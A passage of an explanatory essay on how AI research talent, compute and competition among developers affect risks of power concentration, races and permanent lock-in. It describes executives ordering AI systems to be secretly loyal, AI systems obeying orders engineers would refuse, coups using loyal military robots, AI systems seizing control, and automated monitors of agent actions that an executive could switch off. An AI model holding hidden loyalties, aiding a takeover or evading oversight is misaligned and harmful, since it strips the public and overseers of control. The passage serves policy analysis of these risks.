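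The outcome depends on how quickly developers get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, this limit does not slow an explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, research speeds up once but does not keep accelerating. Nobody has measured this well. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to find out when extra agents stop helping.

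Suppose no organisation can usefully employ more than 100 units of labour at once. A's 620 units then produce no more than a rival's 120, so its additional AI researchers give it no advantage. A would still have more chips for experiments. It could also pull ahead by finding a better way to coordinate agents, which would let it use labour that its rivals would have to leave idle.

AI systems that do research could also strengthen a leader because they presumably won't leave to start competitors. In the earlier example, B waited about four months for someone who knew A's finding to change employers. If only A's AI systems had the finding, no employee could take it to B. B would have to rediscover the method or work it out from A's products, if A released any.

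### When leaders no longer need their staff

Forethought warns that AI could free leaders from needing other people's cooperation, and researchers at AI developers could be among the first people their leaders no longer need. Once AI systems can build better AI systems, only a few executives might still have access to the newest models.

Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. No human engineer would have to help, and the company might no longer employ any who could notice. The new models could build the same loyalty into their successors, including systems that the company later sold to the government or the armed forces.

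An ordinary business decision could make AI systems more obedient than the staff they replace. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity. The system later carries out orders that the engineers might have refused.

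A smaller staff makes exposure less likely long before automation is complete. In the earlier example of an unacceptable plan at A, the chance that somebody would talk is 91% if 120 people know and about 10% if only five know. If AI still cannot do their work, those five might have enormous bargaining power, but they would also be well paid and close to the leadership.

Developers could build part of the lost check into AI systems. Forethought recommends training models to refuse to help with coups and having outsiders audit them for secret loyalties. Anthropic already uses an automatic monitor to screen every action by agents on its main internal platform. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August 2026, and the monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and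 people look at about 50 of them.

Anthropic designed these monitors to catch agents that behave dangerously. They would offer little protection against an executive with the authority to change them or switch them off. Forethought therefore wants security measures that work even against senior executives, and government oversight that a company cannot remove on its own. Spreading researchers across developers would not solve this problem, since every developer could automate its staff's work.

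### How long the distribution of human talent may matter

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (chips multiplied by algorithm quality) would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%.

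Tadepalli's figures imply a fast decline in the work that only people can do. He tracks the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and with each doubling AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At that rate, only about 8% of today's human-only work would remain after a year. At the slow end of his range for how work divides between short and long tasks, about 37% would remain.

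These percentages probably overstate how quickly leading researchers will become replaceable. They come from software and research tasks with measurable completion times, whereas a scientist's choice of direction may take years to prove right or wrong. The human-only share never reaches zero in Tadepalli's model, so he cannot estimate when AI will need no people.

The distribution of human talent will probably matter for at least the next two or three years, and perhaps more at first than it does now. If AI systems then become able to do everything leading researchers do, it will matter much less where those researchers work, and the distribution of compute will matter far more.

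People who change employers before AI systems take over research can still affect the outcome by attracting compute to their new organisations. In the earlier model where investors follow results, the 400 departures had a lasting effect on who owned the compute. If AI systems then took over all research, A's AI workforce would start out 2.5 times as large as a rival's, compared with 4.6 times if the 400 had stayed. But if A kept half of all compute whatever its researchers did, the departures would have no lasting effect.

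## Whether more rivals make lock-in less likely

If the researchers who leave A attract investors and compute, A may end up with four rivals of similar strength. According to the last step of the chain, lock-in then becomes less likely. Whether it does depends on how lock-in would come about. Strong rivals would hinder one developer's plans, but they could also race each other into an accident or agree on a permanent settlement that suits them all.

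### How a dominant power could fix the future

Regimes that meant to last have usually failed to. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss four common causes in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023): foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion at home. They argue that a dominant power could guard against all four once it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

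AGI would make it much easier to preserve a set of goals. The people who drafted a constitution can't explain how it applies to a case they never imagined, but an AI system trained on their views could. Keeping several copies of the system would protect it against damage. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03%. Storing the copies on different continents would also protect the system against local disasters.

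William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how such a power could enforce its rules. The power would train an AGI to uphold a constitution and make all police and military robots obey that constitution. From time to time it would reload the original AGI to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

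A dominant power might even be able to afford an AI guard for every person. Finnveden and his co-authors estimated in 2022 that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year for each guard. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a similar fall would bring that yearly cost to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a dominant power would need so much surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop others from building powerful weapons or settling in space beyond its reach.

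A temporary lead could have permanent effects, even if the technology for permanent control did not yet exist. Leaders might secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

### What could still undo it

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is possible, not how likely it is. Its authors are especially confident that a regime could keep its values stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could halt all progress if necessary. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals while learning about a changing world. The builders might also fail to give AI systems the intended goals, though the authors think this would more likely leave AI systems in charge than return the world to normal politics.

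Other writers are more doubtful. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson sees only one scenario that might let a single power impose stable values everywhere. In it, an AI system suddenly improves itself far beyond all others, and he is sceptical of this. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. A regime that lasted until then would still count as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires only millions of years.

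The argument for permanence also assumes that one institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. Strong rivals would contest it.

### How rivals could stop one developer

If A alone had the strongest models, nobody else could match it at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because groups could keep each other in check. Rivals could also detect abuse. An auditor with weaker AI tools might miss a secret loyalty in A's model, but B's engineers would have tools comparable to A's and a commercial reason to publish what they found.

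Armed forces could protect themselves by buying from several developers. If one developer supplied all of a country's military robots and had made them secretly loyal to its chief executive, the executive would control the whole force. If that developer were one of five equal suppliers, the executive would control a fifth. A fifth could still be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters stopped other forces from intervening.

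Competition would also give the rest of society better access to AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) that competing developers have to sell good products quickly and cheaply. A government could order a monopolist to share its models but later withdraw the order, whereas a developer with rivals loses customers to them if it stops selling. This benefit is smaller for the most dangerous capabilities, which Forethought expects developers to keep from the public for a long time.

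However, more developers mean more leaders who could attempt a takeover. Suppose each leader has a 2% chance of trying, and a monopolist who tries succeeds half the time. The risk of a takeover under a monopoly is then 1%. With five developers, someone is almost five times as likely to try. If rivals reduce each attempt's chance of success to 5%, the risk falls to about 0.5%. If they reduce it only to 20%, the risk rises to about 2%. Forethought considers a sole frontier project much more dangerous, so it must expect rivals to make a large difference. One reason to agree is that some leaders might attempt a takeover only if they saw an easy opportunity, and rivals would make such opportunities rarer.

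### A race between teams

Rivals may also take risks to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this danger:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
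- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and µ and e both equal 1. Both start with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens half the time, so this risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains by reducing safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

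As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from a further cut has dropped to 0.005, the same as the loss, so both teams stop cutting. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from the same cut in safety is only 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, safety falls to s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Extra teams make every team more reckless because each is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster.

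### When extra teams make a race safer

The result changes if teams know something about their capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 6 | Five teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
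| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams reduce the danger only when skill matters a lot and each team knows just its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners. When µ is 6, teams in the bottom quarter of the capability range do so if there are two teams, and teams in the bottom half do so if there are five. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which happens in about 6% of races between two teams and 3% of races between five.

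Real developers fall somewhere between the last two rows. They can test each other's released models but know much less about what their rivals use internally. Researchers who change employers bring some of that information with them. In the model, if five teams learned each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 0.5% to 19% when µ is 6, but fall slightly when µ is 1. Frequent moves between developers could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

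### A short lead leaves less time for caution

When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance. This is a serious problem for the case for spreading talent, because a shorter lead gives the leading team less time to be careful, even though it also makes it harder for that team to dominate everyone else.

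A disaster could also cause lock-in. Forethought's lock-in study counts human extinction as a lock-in event, and AI systems that took control from people might never give it back. Rivals could therefore make permanent rule by one developer's leaders less likely and permanent rule by AI systems more likely.

The model is too simple to show which effect is larger. It has one race with one winner, and no customers, courts or regulators. It also counts a safe AI as a success even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competition can improve safety too, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

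More developers could also make it easier for dangerous models to spread. If thieves had a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from any one developer, they would have a 23% chance of stealing from at least one of five. Forethought expects a single project to have better security but to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive.

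Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that if one company refuses to make a profitable but harmful product, a rival may make it instead. He sees this as a reason to have very few leading companies if one wants developers themselves to influence how AGI is used, but he takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

### One Western project or several

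Hadshar and Davidson compare the present arrangement with a single project that would combine all Western AGI development. Such a project would end racing between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining compute could lengthen America's lead and give it time to pause. But bureaucracy and weaker competition might slow the project, and China might respond by merging its own developers. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause.

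They tentatively oppose centralising, mainly because of the power it would give to a few people. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects could, because several projects would have to share the president's attention. But they stress that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many others put it. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. They also say they would be wrong if governments could not secure several projects, if regulation failed to control racing, or if someone designed reliable checks on a single project. They expect how good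 or bad either arrangement is to matter more than the number of projects.

One proposal would shorten leads without moving any researchers. The leading developer would have to sell models to its rivals that were trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals would never be more than about a year behind. A one-year lead may still be too long if AI systems speed up research.

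### A joint international project

Several governments could also run a single project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

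The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the models, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. The United States could block these decisions but not make them alone. Every founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

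Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one country acting alone, because most democratic leaders don't want to be dictators and each member would fear losing power to the others. If each leader independently had a one in ten chance of being willing to abuse such power, the chance that at least five of nine leaders would be willing is less than one in a thousand. But this safeguard applies only to decisions that America can't make alone.

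The project would also create a monopoly, at least for a while, to leave time for caution. Forethought tentatively prefers the project to the other feasible options, but worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. This preference conflicts less with Hadshar and Davidson's verdict than it seems to, because they worried about a project tied closely to one government, and the coalition's voting rules and switches are meant to prevent that.

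The distribution of talent between countries would affect America's negotiations with its partners. The partners could offer America their researchers, who might otherwise be reluctant to help one country become dominant. The partners could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects.

### Lock-in without a single winner

Several powers could lock in the future together. MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems would enforce. Two countries would train their police and military AI to uphold a treaty and let each other check that they had done so. Both might benefit, because neither would have to fear the other breaking it. But people outside the negotiations would have to live with the result. A handful of developers could similarly agree, for example, that none of their models would ever help anyone build a competing one.

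A balance of power could also become permanent without any agreement. If defence became much easier than attack, everyone could keep what they already held. MacAskill suggests in a Forethought essay that this might happen in space. If the first to reach a star system could defend it for ever, whoever was strongest when settlement began could keep most of the resources.

A government could also take control of all the developers. Spreading researchers across developers would then offer little protection, because everyone who stayed would work for the same project. The public might know very little about this project. According to Bostrom, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Bostrom wants people and governments around the world to own shares in AGI companies,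 so that many powerful groups would lose money if one government seized the companies.

Finally, competition could push every developer towards the same outcome. If one developer cut its costs by replacing its staff with obedient AI systems, its rivals might have to do the same to survive. Developers might also all train their systems to hold today's popular moral views. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who form their own views. If so, five developers that trained their systems to hold the same views could end that progress, just as one could.

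### Restraint among a few developers

In principle, a small group of developers should find it easier to agree on a pause. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of accepting, a group of two will all accept 64% of the time and a group of five 33% of the time. Each extra developer also adds another set of data centres to inspect.

The events of 2026 are a rough test, because only a few companies were training frontier models. Employees of several of them agreed on the July statement about a coordinated slowdown, but they asked only for preparations. The companies' voluntary accord with the government also did not commit them to slowing down.

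Restraint was harder when it cost a company business. In the Pentagon dispute, one willing competitor was enough to undercut Anthropic's refusal, even though there were few frontier developers. This suggests that having few developers makes it easier for them to talk to each other, but isn't enough to make them give up business. An industry of twenty frontier developers might have done worse, but none exists for comparison.

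A developer can also pause without its rivals' agreement. If it is four months ahead and its rivals learn nothing from it, it can stop for four months before they catch up. With a one-month lead, it can stop for only a month. A pause of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a developer would accept a longer one, or that its rivals would join it.

The few parties that could agree to a pause could also agree to keep everyone else out. Forethought tries to limit this danger by making its proposed treaty temporary. Members would have to negotiate a lasting arrangement within five years of the first AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But if MacAskill is right about escape velocity, five years might be enough for whoever controlled the project to secure their position in the negotiations.
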